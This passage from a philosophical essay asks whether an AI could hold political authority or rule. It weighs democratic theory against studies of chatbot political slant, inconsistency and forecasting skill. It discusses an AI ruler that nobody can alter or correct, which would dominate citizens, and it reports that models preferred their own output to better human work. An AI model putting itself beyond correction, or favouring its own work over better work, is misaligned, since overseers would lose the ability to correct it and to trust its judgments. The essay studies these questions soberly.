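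It is harder still to tell whether $90 is the *right* tax, because no later measurement can settle the value judgments behind it. Each citizen has to judge the AI's moral record by her own standards, as the admirers of Ada and Ben did. Some evidence also suggests that people judge moral advice partly by who seems to be giving it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants believed their advice came from ChatGPT and others believed the same advice came from a moral adviser. Among participants who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it was ChatGPT's rated it more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6) but gave its source less moral authority (2.79 against 3.19). The comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, so it may exaggerate or hide the effect of the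 label. But if a label can make the same advice seem more plausible, plausibility is an unreliable guide to moral expertise.

People can partly tell when an AI adviser is less reliable, but they may still find it persuasive. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated AI advisers 5.4 out of 7 for reliability in a "helpful" condition and 4.0 in a "mixed" one. The gap was smaller for human advisers, at 4.3 against 3.8. Yet participants found even the mixed AI more persuasive than the helpful humans, at 5.3 against 4.5.

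Rost extends the worry about evaluating a far more capable AI to Raz's test, which requires subjects to be able to assess an authority's performance but not to understand its reasoning. They could often assess factual forecasts without understanding much. But if a moral verdict struck everyone as wrong, they would have to decide whether they or the AI were mistaken. The AI's record would help only if they had already come to agree with earlier verdicts that had surprised them.

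### One AI or several rivals

If several AIs compete for the public's trust, different groups may well choose different ones. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. On posts that both systems rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. These were questions of fact, where agreement should be easiest. The systems are now old, and better ones may agree more. The figures also record which AI people consulted, whereas Viehoff's condition concerns which one they could reliably identify. But they show that a factual record doesn't guarantee that people will check it and settle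 on the same system.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, warns that AI models may split along ideological lines. But Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* offers some evidence that people with different politics share a standard for recognising slant. It found that even Democrats agreed that almost all the major models of 2025 leaned left on contentious questions, and that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. However, a chatbot can avoid slant by setting out both sides of an argument, while an AI that sets a carbon tax has to choose a number. Two citizens could agree that an AI had described their dispute fairly and still disagree about whether it had resolved it correctly.

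Americans in the same research judged Grok's answers the most left-wing of all, although Republicans were the ones who favoured it for checking facts on X. The two studies used different questions and different groups, so the findings don't contradict each other. They suggest that some people choose an AI for its brand or owner rather than its answers.

If one AI drove out its rivals and everyone used it, that wouldn't show that most people could tell it judges policy better than they do. It might have won because it was cheap or came with every phone. If it tailored its moral advice to each user, everyone might find it wise, but it would be advising a green activist to support $140 and a steelworker to support $70. To govern, it would have to give them both the same figure, and at least one of them would then have less reason to think it wise.

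A single AI might still be everyone's second choice, as Ada was for half her country. Its advantage would be largest when people mostly need to act together, such as when dividing scarce water among farms in a drought. If the other farmers already follow the AI's schedule, each farmer has a good reason to follow it too. But this reason comes from the need to coordinate, so it would also apply to a mediocre AI that everybody followed.

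### Is familiarity enough?

Following a good AI just because it is the one you have always used doesn't meet Viehoff's description of following an opaque policy, because people who follow such a policy still have to regard someone as having authority over them. A child thinks she has to do what her mother says, but someone who asks a chatbot every day for recipes, legal tips and opinions on tax may trust it a great deal without ever thinking she must obey it. Familiarity would become a marker of authority only if it became customary to treat the familiar AI's directives as binding.

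Such a custom would be at least as fragile as obedience to the temple keeper. The keeper's successors take years to decline, but a company can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight. The AI may not care about gifts and admiration, but the company that owns it has strong reasons to want the public's obedience, and could keep it while spending less on the model's judgment. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests that people defer to AI partly because it seems human and they credit it with unusual objectivity or intelligence. A company can strengthen those impressions without making the AI more reliable.

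An AI has one advantage over a temple keeper. Independent testers can examine it repeatedly, and a government can withdraw it if it gets worse. Similar supervision makes parents' authority safer. But this supervision works only while somebody has the power to remove the AI, and the more effective it is, the less the AI resembles a ruler.

### An office for the AI

Viehoff's argument leaves much more room for putting experts in office. If an office already has authority, people benefit when a more reliable person holds it, whether or not they can tell that she is more reliable. Captains who obey the harbour master because he is the harbour master will have fewer collisions under a better one, even if none of them could have identified the better candidate. Only those who appoint the harbour master need to judge the candidates.

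Viehoff thinks they should discount that judgment because they are fallible, and discount it more the longer the appointment will last. Voters who choose someone for four years can reasonably select for current problems, but a constitution may fix the qualifications for a century, during which the country might come to need quite different virtues. This counts against giving any particular AI a permanent place, however well it handles today's problems.

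Parliament could therefore create an office to set the carbon tax and appoint an AI to it. The steelworks' duty to pay would then come from parliament's authority, whether or not its owner thought the AI was wise. The public wouldn't have to agree on an expert either, because parliament would have chosen one for everybody. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a similar solution to disputes over which moral constraints an AI should have. When nobody can establish which moral view is correct, giving a say to everyone affected by the constraints is supposed to provide the political justification that moral theory can't.

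However, this solution depends on the office having authority that doesn't come from the AI's expertise. Viehoff suggests that many offices get their authority partly from the equality of the procedures behind them. If so, he thinks preserving that equality may generally take priority over getting more reliable decisions, though he leaves the full defence for elsewhere. A parliament that gives an AI control of one tax and can take it back keeps the procedure that gives the office its authority. If it handed over everything for good, citizens would eventually be obeying an AI that no electorate of their own had chosen, and its defenders could no longer justify that obedience by pointing to a working parliament.

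## Could citizens reasonably doubt that an AI judges policy better?

Parliament would have little reason to appoint an AI to set the carbon tax unless the AI judged the matter better than the people who set it now. Anyone who wants an AI to rule outright is claiming that it judges better on every subject. Estlund grants that knowledge improves judgment, but his main reason for doubting such claims is that whatever makes a group knowledgeable may also give it traits that make its judgment worse.

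### Traits that travel with knowledge

Estlund developed this "demographic objection" against Mill in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). He granted that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely than it would have without education. But he denied that this justifies giving the educated part more votes. Suppose the people who sought an education were more racist than everyone else, and still were after they graduated. Education would have improved their judgment, but they might still judge worse than their uneducated neighbours.

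An epistocrat can try to correct for this. If graduates are disproportionately white, rich and male, the state can give the extra votes to a sample of graduates with the same mix of race, class and sex as the whole country. It can also adjust for religion if a critic raises it. But some traits, such as racism, are very hard to measure, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Estlund imagines that graduates turn out to be unusually sexually frustrated and that this makes them vote for puritanical laws, which nobody would have controlled for. Estlund later put this kind of suspicion to Caplan. Estlund thinks a citizen can reasonably hold it, given the history of governments that privileged some citizens over others, and that this is enough to defeat the case for extra votes.

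Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), recast the objection as a case of selection bias, a familiar problem in medicine. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but the people who take them may still have more heart disease than the people who don't, because their high risk led them to take statins. Something similar could happen with political knowledge. Few people have much to gain from studying politics, so many of those who study it may be partisans looking for arguments for their side.

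Suppose learning about the candidates makes anyone 10 percentage points more likely to pick the better one. Apathetic voters pick correctly 55% of the time without this knowledge and 65% of the time with it, while partisans do so 40% and 50% of the time. If nine in ten of those who pass a voting exam are partisans, and nine in ten of those who fail are apathetic, then those who pass will choose correctly 51.5% of the time and those who fail 53.5%. The exam would exclude the group that votes better on average, even though knowledge helps everybody.

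Ingham and Wiens think nobody knows whether real electorates are like this, because finding out would require agreement on which candidates were better. So they conclude only that we have no reason to expect an exam to improve elections.

### Brennan's two replies

Brennan separates two versions of the objection. The first is that it is unfair in itself for an electorate to be richer, whiter and more male than the country. The second is that such an electorate will make worse decisions, especially for people who are already disadvantaged.

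In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), a blog post adapted from an earlier paper, Brennan replies that real democracies have skewed electorates too. Advantaged people vote at higher rates, even in countries with compulsory voting, so they have more influence as a group although each person has one vote. He ranks eight systems by how well they avoid this problem. The simulated oracle comes first, followed by the lottery that trains a random group of citizens to vote. Compulsory and voluntary universal suffrage come third and fourth, and plural voting and restricted suffrage come last. By his own ranking, the objection still counts against Mill's scheme and voting exams, the forms of epistocracy people usually have in mind.

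The earlier paper, *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), says that the version of the objection about bad outcomes relies on questionable empirical assumptions. Brennan mainly means the assumption that people vote for their own interests, which he thinks they mostly don't. Ingham and Wiens answer that the skew could do harm even if voters aren't selfish. In one of their examples, a racial minority distrusts a party because of its history, and in one election this distrust happens to lead them to the better choice. Most university graduates come from the majority and lack that distrust, so more of them choose wrongly, although they are neither selfish nor prejudiced.

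The lottery is a better answer to selection bias than Brennan's ranking suggests. It works like a randomised trial. The state picks voters at random before training them, so they haven't selected themselves by taking an interest in politics. As long as most of those drawn agree to take part, there is no reason to expect them to be unusually partisan. The simulated oracle is still open to selection bias because its informed voters chose to study politics.

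### The same doubt about democracy

Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, applies the objection to democracy, as Mulligan did. If race, class and gender inevitably bias people, as Estlund says, they bias the uninformed as well. Diversity might make a large electorate wiser, but polarisation or ignorance could cancel the benefit. Someone living under an epistocracy would therefore have no more reason to expect better decisions from democracy than we have to expect them from epistocracy.

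This has some awkward consequences. Mill thought giving women the vote would improve government as well as being just, and Gibbons points out that a sceptic of the time could have answered him with a demographic objection. Some philosophers today would give young people more voting power because they have a greater stake in the distant future. But young people may also be less mature, so we can't be confident that giving them more votes would improve decisions about the climate. Estlund had already accepted part of this, writing that his argument couldn't show equal voting to be wiser than unequal voting and that he wasn't trying to defend equal voting.

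One reply is that democracies have a long record and epistocracies have almost none. Gibbons answers that a good record for democracy in general doesn't show that any particular reform will work. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to replace a parliament with an AI, because that would be a much bigger change than lowering the voting age.

But an AI could also gain the advantage of having a record. If one had set the carbon tax for thirty years with good results, the same caution would count against handing the job back to parliament. So the objection gives a country reason to try an AI on a small scale before trusting it with more, without implying that the trial must fail.

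### How an AI could acquire hidden faults

Nobody selects an AI from among the citizens, so it can't be disproportionately rich or male. But it could still pick up faults along with its knowledge. A model learns from text, and people who write a lot differ from people who don't. If frequent writers tend to share a blind spot, such as what it costs to heat a farmhouse, the model may learn it from them along with economics.

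Developers also influence a model when they decide which answers to reward in training and which version to release. If they release the version that scores best on their tests, they are selecting for measured competence, just as a voting exam would. Something that raises the scores might also distort the model's judgment of policy. For example, if graders prefer confident answers, training might produce a model that has broad knowledge but rarely presents a question as close.

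Copying an AI makes any such fault more serious. Voters' random mistakes may cancel out, but if every ministry consults a copy of the same model, the copies will tend to make the same mistakes. Consulting several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

However, an AI is much easier to examine than a graduate. Testers can ask it to judge the same bill a thousand times, changing only one word, such as the name of the party that proposed it. No comparable test can show how a graduate would have voted if she had been raised in a different religion. Some of the traits that Estlund thought impossible to measure in people can therefore be measured in an AI.

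### Slant and inconsistency in current models

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a policy questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He also asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the government's information booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh. He left one of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, out of most of the analysis because it almost always refused to answer in the main version of the test.

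The models agreed most with the left on the questionnaire, as earlier research had found, but most with the centre on the referendums. On average, they were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, and 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums. Barmettler suggests that a model may support progressive principles but reject specific bills when presented with the trade-offs. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on only 8, and both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones.

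The language of the question mattered a lot for some models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the referendums and Claude on 94%, but Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions.

Barmettler also found that models from different developers agreed with one another on the questionnaire more than politicians from a single party did (92.3% versus 88.6%). Whether a model was American, Chinese or European made no detectable difference. A government that consulted three models from three countries would get something closer to one opinion than to three, and might not realize it.

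These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev 2026) tested more recent models through the chat interfaces that ordinary users see. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups to score 40 actions of the last four American administrations from −5 to +5 for their effect on the long-term flourishing of Americans. He also had the chatbots score 15 hypothetical reforms, for a total of 16,500 judgments.

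The answers were quite stable. When two different set-ups scored the same action on the same day, one called it good and the other bad only about 4% of the time. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

Someone who voted for Trump will probably see those averages as proof of political slant, while someone who voted against him may think the chatbots are right. The chatbots' agreement with each other can't settle which voter is correct, because three of the five set-ups ran on models from one company, Anthropic, and all the models may have learned from much the same text. One of Anthropic's models also helped choose the 40 actions. Vasilyev measures only how stable the scores are and doesn't try to explain them.

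He also found that the services changed three times during the month in ways that shifted the judgments but were barely visible, if at all, to users. For instance, on five days in the week before Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, the old version gave markedly more neutral scores.

### Can testing remove the doubt?

Tests for inconsistency are useful because testers don't need to know the right answer. If a model supports a bill in German and opposes the same bill in Romansh, it is wrong in at least one of those languages. Testers can look for similar faults by swapping the names of parties or changing the order of the questions. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude in Barmettler's study suggest that developers can largely get rid of such faults.

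Slant is harder to detect, because a model that leans the same way every time passes all these tests. Testers need some idea of where an unbiased judge would stand before they can call the lean an error. They might choose the middle of public opinion, but that isn't always right. A model tuned to agree with the typical voter of 1900 would probably have opposed votes for women. Models that lean left on a questionnaire aren't necessarily mistaken, since the left might be right about those questions, and the same goes for their centrism on referendums.

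A citizen who distrusts an AI because it leans away from his politics hasn't shown that it judges badly. But he can point to a real finding, and the AI's supporters can't show that the lean comes from better judgment without assuming that their own politics are correct. His doubt is better founded than that of Estlund's citizen, who suspects graduates of a flaw nobody has identified.

Even if developers removed every fault that anyone could detect, somebody could still say that there might be another, and no amount of testing would prove otherwise. But if reasonable objections need some evidence, as Mulligan argued, this doubt would count for less with each year that the AI did well. To tell whether it had done well, its supporters would need questions that have correct answers.

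### Prediction, analysis and moral judgment

Forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points per question. Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

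The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, says he now thinks it is close between AI and the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with them. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, language models were already forecasting better than the average member of the public by October 2025.

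It would therefore be hard to reasonably deny that the best AI systems predict political and economic events better than a typical voter does. But forecasting tournaments score predictions about what will happen, and a government choosing a carbon tax needs to know what *would* happen under each rate. If parliament chooses $90, nobody will see what $140 would have done, so nobody can score a prediction about it. An AI with an excellent tournament record probably has some skill at such questions, but the record doesn't measure that skill directly.

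Governments also need people who can work out which questions to ask and what the answers mean. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% in October 2026. Epoch tested newer models a month later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

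The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That would be a serious fault in a government adviser, because a minister who asked an AI to choose between its own plan and a better one from the civil service might get the wrong answer. Still, these tasks aren't government work, and Epoch's standard is so demanding that many members of parliament would fail it. The results show that the best current models don't yet match good human analysts at this kind of work, but they don't show that parliaments do it better than the models.

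Neither kind of test measures moral judgment. Vasilyev's study comes closer to policy advice than the others, but he had to settle several moral questions himself before the chatbots could answer. He told them to consider only effects on the United States and, for the reforms, to look 50 years ahead and treat a prevented death as worth about $10 million. Under those instructions, a carbon tax would get no credit for preventing a flood in Bangladesh. If he had told the chatbots to count everyone in the world equally, the case for the tax might have looked much stronger.

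A citizen today would therefore be unreasonable to dismiss an AI's forecasts, but could reasonably doubt its analysis. Its moral judgment has no comparable track record. Better models may soon make it unreasonable to doubt the analysis too, but they won't by themselves provide a set of correct moral answers to check an AI's judgment against.

### An AI against a parliament that has one

Most of these comparisons are between an AI and individual people, but an AI ruler would replace a whole system of government. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy can put particularly competent people in power, because voters elect representatives who then have considerable freedom to decide. They also argue that it does this in a way that escapes the demographic objection. If they are right, an AI has to outdo legislators who have officials, committees and an opposition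 looking for mistakes, and who can consult the same AI.

Access to the AI doesn't guarantee that parliament will judge at least as well as the AI. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and parliament rejects its advice 12 times. If the AI was wrong in 7 of those 12 cases, parliament corrects 7 errors, adds 5 of its own and ends up right 92 times. If the AI was wrong in only 4 of them, parliament ends up right 86 times, which is worse than if it had always followed the AI.

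Parliament therefore only has to be good at noticing when the AI has gone wrong, which is a different skill from being the better judge overall. If all ten of the AI's mistakes came from underestimating what it costs to heat a farmhouse, a few rural members might spot most of them, even if they were worse than the AI at everything else.

### Do many heads still help?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has turned this thought into a general argument for democracy. As *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* explains, she thinks we should judge a political system by the intelligence of the group, not the competence of its members. Experts tend to share blind spots, so a less expert but more varied group may do better. She relies on a mathematical result called the Diversity Trumps Ability theorem.

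The theorem is about people searching for the best solution to a hard problem. Each person has a few ways of improving a proposal and gets stuck when none works. If the most able people all think alike, they get stuck in the same place, but in a varied group somebody can usually continue from where another person stopped. For example, a room full of economists might see nothing wrong with a carbon tax design until a farmer points out its effect on fertiliser prices and a nurse points out that some patients can't turn their heating down. A varied group drawn at random will beat a group of the best individuals under certain conditions, including that its members are reasonably able and that the problem is too hard for any one of them to solve every time.

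Landemore argues that including more people is "the cheapest, simplest way to ensure great cognitive diversity", because people naturally differ in how they think. This is a good argument for a large assembly over a small committee of similar experts. But the theorem assumes that everyone can recognise a better proposal once somebody suggests it. In politics, the farmer's suggestion may look like an improvement to half of the assembly and a giveaway to the other half. Gibbons's point about polarisation applies here because a divided assembly may have all the ideas it needs and still reject the best of them.

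Larger numbers may not help at all when the participants are AI systems. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the tournament lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, whereas a team of the ten best almost drew with them. The weaker bots lowered the team's score more than any variety they brought raised it. Bots may differ from one another much less than people do, so this doesn't directly test Landemore's view, but it does suggest that an AI government couldn't get the benefits of a diverse assembly just by running more models.

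The argument gets weaker as the best judge improves. Estlund notes that Aristotle, whose defence of the many resembles Landemore's, allowed for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would gain nothing and might do harm. Aristotle thought such a person should rule. Likewise, a team of a modern chess program and a hundred club players would do best to play the program's moves. In the earlier example, if the AI were right 99 times in 100, a parliament that rejected its advice 12 times would correct at most one error and add at least 11. The theorem doesn't apply in such cases, because it requires that no single participant can nearly always find the best answer alone.

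Citizens would still know some things the AI didn't, such as how cold a particular farmhouse gets, but the AI could ask them. Estlund makes a similar point about human rulers, who could listen to everyone and then vote among themselves. The value of a varied discussion is a reason to let people speak, but showing that they should also decide takes a further argument.

*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that if the state takes away some people's votes because they are incompetent, it signals that their opinions are worth little, and those who can still vote will be less inclined to listen to them. Privileged groups already tend to avoid uncomfortable conversations with disadvantaged ones, and exclusion would make this worse. The argument is strong against a voting exam but weaker against an AI ruler, which would single nobody out and might listen to a farm labourer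 as patiently as to a professor. Whether it did would depend on its training, and the labourer could not vote it out if it stopped listening.

Landemore's argument holds up best where decisions depend on values. The examples with 100 decisions specified which of the AI's answers were mistakes. Suppose instead that the AI recommends a tax of $140, and parliament rejects it as too hard on poor households. Parliament may have corrected an error or made one, and we can't tell which from the AI's record on steel exports. A citizen can believe that members from poor districts noticed a burden the AI gave too little weight, without ignoring any evidence. If a far more capable AI regularly persuaded that citizen that they were wrong, their doubts would become harder to defend. Until then, they can accept every forecast the AI makes and still reasonably doubt that $140 is the right tax.

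## Does rule by an AI make citizens unequal or dominated?

A citizen who no longer doubted that $140 was the right tax might still object to having no say in it. Many recent defenders of democracy would take that objection seriously, because they value democracy mainly as a way for people to live as equals. They often compare it to a personal relationship. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014) describes a husband who decides where the children go to school, where the family goes on holiday and what everyone eats for dinner. His wife may let him decide because she doesn't care. But if she couldn't have an equal say even when a decision mattered to her, they don't have a marriage of equals, however well he chooses.

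### What is wrong with unequal power?

Viehoff thinks equals need more than the same rights and concern for each other's interests. They also need roughly equal power over their relationship and must be willing not to exploit advantages such as money or strength. Meeting these conditions can mean giving up better decisions. In one of his examples, a couple want to lead a Christian life, and one of them is a church deacon who knows much more about what that involves. If the deacon made all the important decisions, the couple would come closer to their ideal but would no longer be equals.

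Citizens likewise disagree about taxes but need a single set of rules. If the richest or best-armed people impose the rules they prefer, everyone else is subject to their power. Viehoff's solution is for everyone to obey a procedure that gives each person an equal say. So he objects to some citizens having more control than others over the rules they share.

Thomas Christiano's slightly different objection, as Viehoff reports it, is that people have a "pre-eminent" interest in others publicly treating them as equals. Fair laws alone can't satisfy this interest, because people disagree about what is fair, and a law that does give your interests equal weight may look to you like contempt. An equal say is a form of respect that everyone can see. On this view, giving people unequal power is wrong because it publicly treats some people's judgment as worth less. Viehoff replies that I can respect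 your ability to judge without treating your vote as a reason to do something I think mistaken. He concludes that Christiano hasn't explained why outvoted citizens must obey, but has plausibly shown why democratic institutions are valuable.

Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, objects to one person's standing below another as bad in itself. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, explains that the hierarchies Kolodny objects to consist of untempered disparities in power, authority and regard. Slavery and caste are the extreme cases. A disparity is less objectionable if it covers few areas of life or is easy to escape. The state's power covers a great deal and is very hard to escape, and the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Democracy helps because it gives everyone the same opportunity to influence what those people do. Sharp notes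 that Kolodny now leaves open whether a society could avoid hierarchy without democracy by tempering official power in enough other ways.

### A ruler with no social rank

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that analyses everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. He thinks the social equality argument for democracy may not work against an algocrat. Monarchies and oligarchies violate equality because giving some people more power implies that they are wiser or worthier than the rest. But an algocrat isn't a person, wouldn't live among us and wouldn't demand privileges. Lechterman doesn't conclude that democracy is obsolete, but he thinks its defenders may need other arguments, such as that people might feel alienated under laws they had no part in making.

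Two of the theories he is challenging support him. Viehoff says that people in a dispute can remain equals by flipping a coin or by submitting to an impartial arbitrator, who isn't a party to their relationship. For Viehoff, it matters that nobody has more say than anyone else, which is also true when nobody has any say.

Kolodny's theory is even more favourable to Lechterman, because it concerns only how people rank against one another. In *Authors Meet The Critics* (2025), a discussion of his book, Kolodny repeats that only natural individuals can be one another's inferiors or superiors. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, point out that Kolodny also looks favourably on inherited laws, since the dead can't be anyone's social superiors. They say that automated systems can't be anyone's social superiors either.

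Christiano's theory is harder to answer. An AI ruler would treat everyone's judgment equally, but only because it would count nobody's. That insults nobody in particular, but it doesn't give anyone the public respect that an equal say is supposed to provide. Rost remarks that people may also be unable to tell whether a far more capable ruler is treating them as equals, even if it is. Suppose the AI exempts one region from the carbon tax and explains that a hundred other policies make up for this elsewhere. The explanation may be true, but people who can't check it will see only that their neighbours pay less.

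### Equal under the same ruler

The subjects of an absolute king might be equal to one another, but they would all still be subordinate to him. Likewise, citizens could be subordinate to an AI even if it ranked none of them above another. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from equality among citizens, but Lechterman also relies on the claim that nobody can be socially inferior to a machine.

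We can test that claim by imagining that a machine replaces the king and issues the same decrees. His subjects would no longer have to bow to a man who is no better than they are, or see his relatives receive titles, but they would still have to obey. Their remaining complaint seems to be about being ruled, not about their rank, which suggests that Kolodny is right to treat inferiority as a relation between people.

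How much this helps the AI may depend on how people relate to it. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Philip Pettit explains that for Kolodny, a difference in power becomes subordination only when it registers with the people involved, for example when the weaker person submits out of fear or gratitude. Citizens could submit to an AI in this way. If it spoke to each of them by name, remembered their complaints and rewarded courtesy, it would be much more like a social superior than the remote system Lechterman describes is.

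A second reply is that subjection to the AI would still be asymmetrical, since the AI could bind the steelworks and nobody could bind the AI. An arbitrator also has power that the parties lack, and Viehoff doesn't object to that. But he thinks an arbitrator's authority depends on a dispute. If every citizen agreed on a carbon tax of $70, an arbitrator would have nothing to settle. A king, or an AI that ruled outright, could still order them to pay $90. Viehoff's argument might therefore support letting an AI settle disagreements between citizens, but it wouldn't give the AI authority to overrule them when they agree.

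Sparks and Jayaram identify another asymmetry. An offender can blame the judge who sentences them, whereas people in the lower castes of a caste system may not reproach those above them. Citizens could criticise an automated system's decisions, but there would be little point in resenting the system if it had nothing like a will. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being open to one another's blame may be part of living as equals, though they aren't sure how much of it a democratic community needs. This is a real difference between judges and machines, but it doesn't show that the machine ranks higher, because resenting a thermostat is also pointless and thermostats don't rank above us.

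### The people behind the machine

The third reply is the most damaging to Lechterman's challenge. Somebody has to train an AI ruler, run its computers and pay for its electricity. Sharp describes Kolodny's principle of supersession: if one party controls how a second uses its power over a third, the third is subordinate to the first. Voters who jointly control their officials benefit from this principle, because they share the highest power equally. But if a company's directors can change the AI that sets everyone's taxes, the directors have the highest power, and they are people who live among us and may well want privileges.

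They would have this power even if they never used it. Pettit distinguishes being under someone's power from facing the possibility that someone will acquire such power. A company that could retrain the AI tonight already has power over every taxpayer, while a competitor that might buy the company next year doesn't have it yet. He adds that people must know about a power to have it in the full sense. An engineer who didn't know that her login could change the carbon tax would acquire power over the steelworks on the day she found out, even if its owner never did.

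Having trained an AI is different from being able to alter it now. Developers who chose its values and then permanently lost access would be somewhat like people who wrote an old constitution, since they couldn't use the AI to punish anyone who annoyed them. But they would still be alive and could benefit from the values they chose. If they had trained the AI to treat technology companies leniently, giving up access afterwards would do little for equality.

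Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that automated systems are just tools of the people who design them. They answer that a rule fixed in advance is already better than an official's decision in each case, because people know what to expect. They also think a system would not simply transmit its makers' wishes if elected representatives adopted it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors that everyone could accept. This standard is plausible for a system that issues traffic fines, but it is much harder to apply to an AI that governs on every subject, because nobody could list in advance all the factors it might have to consider.

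Supporters of an AI ruler therefore have to decide who can alter it. If a few people can, they are everyone else's superiors. If an elected parliament can, no citizen stands above the others, but parliament could then take back the AI's office. Only an AI that nobody can alter has no human superiors behind it, and nobody could correct such an AI.

### Why a kind master is still a master

An AI that nobody can correct may not make anyone socially inferior, but it is a clear worry under republicanism, the tradition that Pettit defends. The republican idea of freedom comes from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. In the republican view, even slaves whose kind masters let them do much as they liked were unfree, because they could do so only for as long as their masters allowed.

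Pettit calls this condition domination. A person's choice is dominated if another agent has the power to interfere with it more or less at will, whether or not the agent ever does. Interference includes removing an option, adding a penalty, making a threat and deceiving someone about what the options are. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker can say what he wants only because the employer allows it. Domination is most serious when it affects the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference.

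Suppose an AI governs superbly and never silences anyone. If it controls the police and no one can overrule it, every newspaper still publishes by its permission. Its supporters might say that its values make it certain never to close one. Pettit would answer that people can have a master even when the risk of interference is low. The reason the AI won't interfere does matter. If it can only set a carbon tax between $60 and $120, and the courts would ignore any other order, it has no power over newspapers, whatever its values. If it could close them but has been trained not to want to, everyone's freedom depends on how well that training worked.

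Democratic governments can interfere with people too. According to Pettit's theory, as Sparks and Jayaram summarise it, a government doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. This requires equal votes, laws based on reasons that everyone can accept, and a way to contest decisions. A steelworks that loses a fair vote on the carbon tax can then put the loss down to "tough luck" rather than a master's will. An AI that nobody could remove would fail this test of equal control even if it set the same tax.

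Kolodny objects that this standard makes domination inescapable. Any group of your neighbours could overpower you if they all decided to, so on Pettit's view they would seem to dominate you already. Pettit replies that people who might band together are not yet an agent with power over anyone. They become one only if they know they could count on each other's support, like café customers who are hostile to a newcomer and know that the others will back them up. This reply is fairly convincing for neighbours, but it doesn't apply to an AI that runs every ministry, because such an AI can act without first finding allies.

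### Does domination need a will?

On Pettit's view, earthquakes and recessions don't dominate anyone because they aren't agents. Sparks and Jayaram apply the same reasoning to automation. When a camera replaces a police officer at a red light, how drivers are treated no longer depends on the officer's mood or on whether they show enough deference. They think republicans should welcome this because the camera has no will to impose. But they make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they regard as a remote prospect.

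Pettit's definition of an agent suggests that an AI ruler would fall within this exception. He says an agent is a system that reliably achieves its goals in varied circumstances, guided by how it represents those circumstances. A town council is an agent if it works out how to reduce danger on the roads or at the beach. So is a team of lifeguards with a ready plan for each kind of emergency. The team would dominate swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who could enter the water. An AI that kept emissions falling through a recession and a cold winter would have to work out new plans, as the council does. To do so, it would have to represent what its orders could make people do, which may be all the awareness of its power that Pettit requires.

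People could depend on an AI ruler's will even if the AI weren't conscious. They depend on its will if the way it treats them varies with its goals and how it responds to them. This could be equally true of two AI rulers that behave identically, only one of which is conscious. An editor would have the same reason to avoid provoking either. An earthquake can also frighten people, but they don't depend on its will, because nobody can placate it or provoke it into retaliating.

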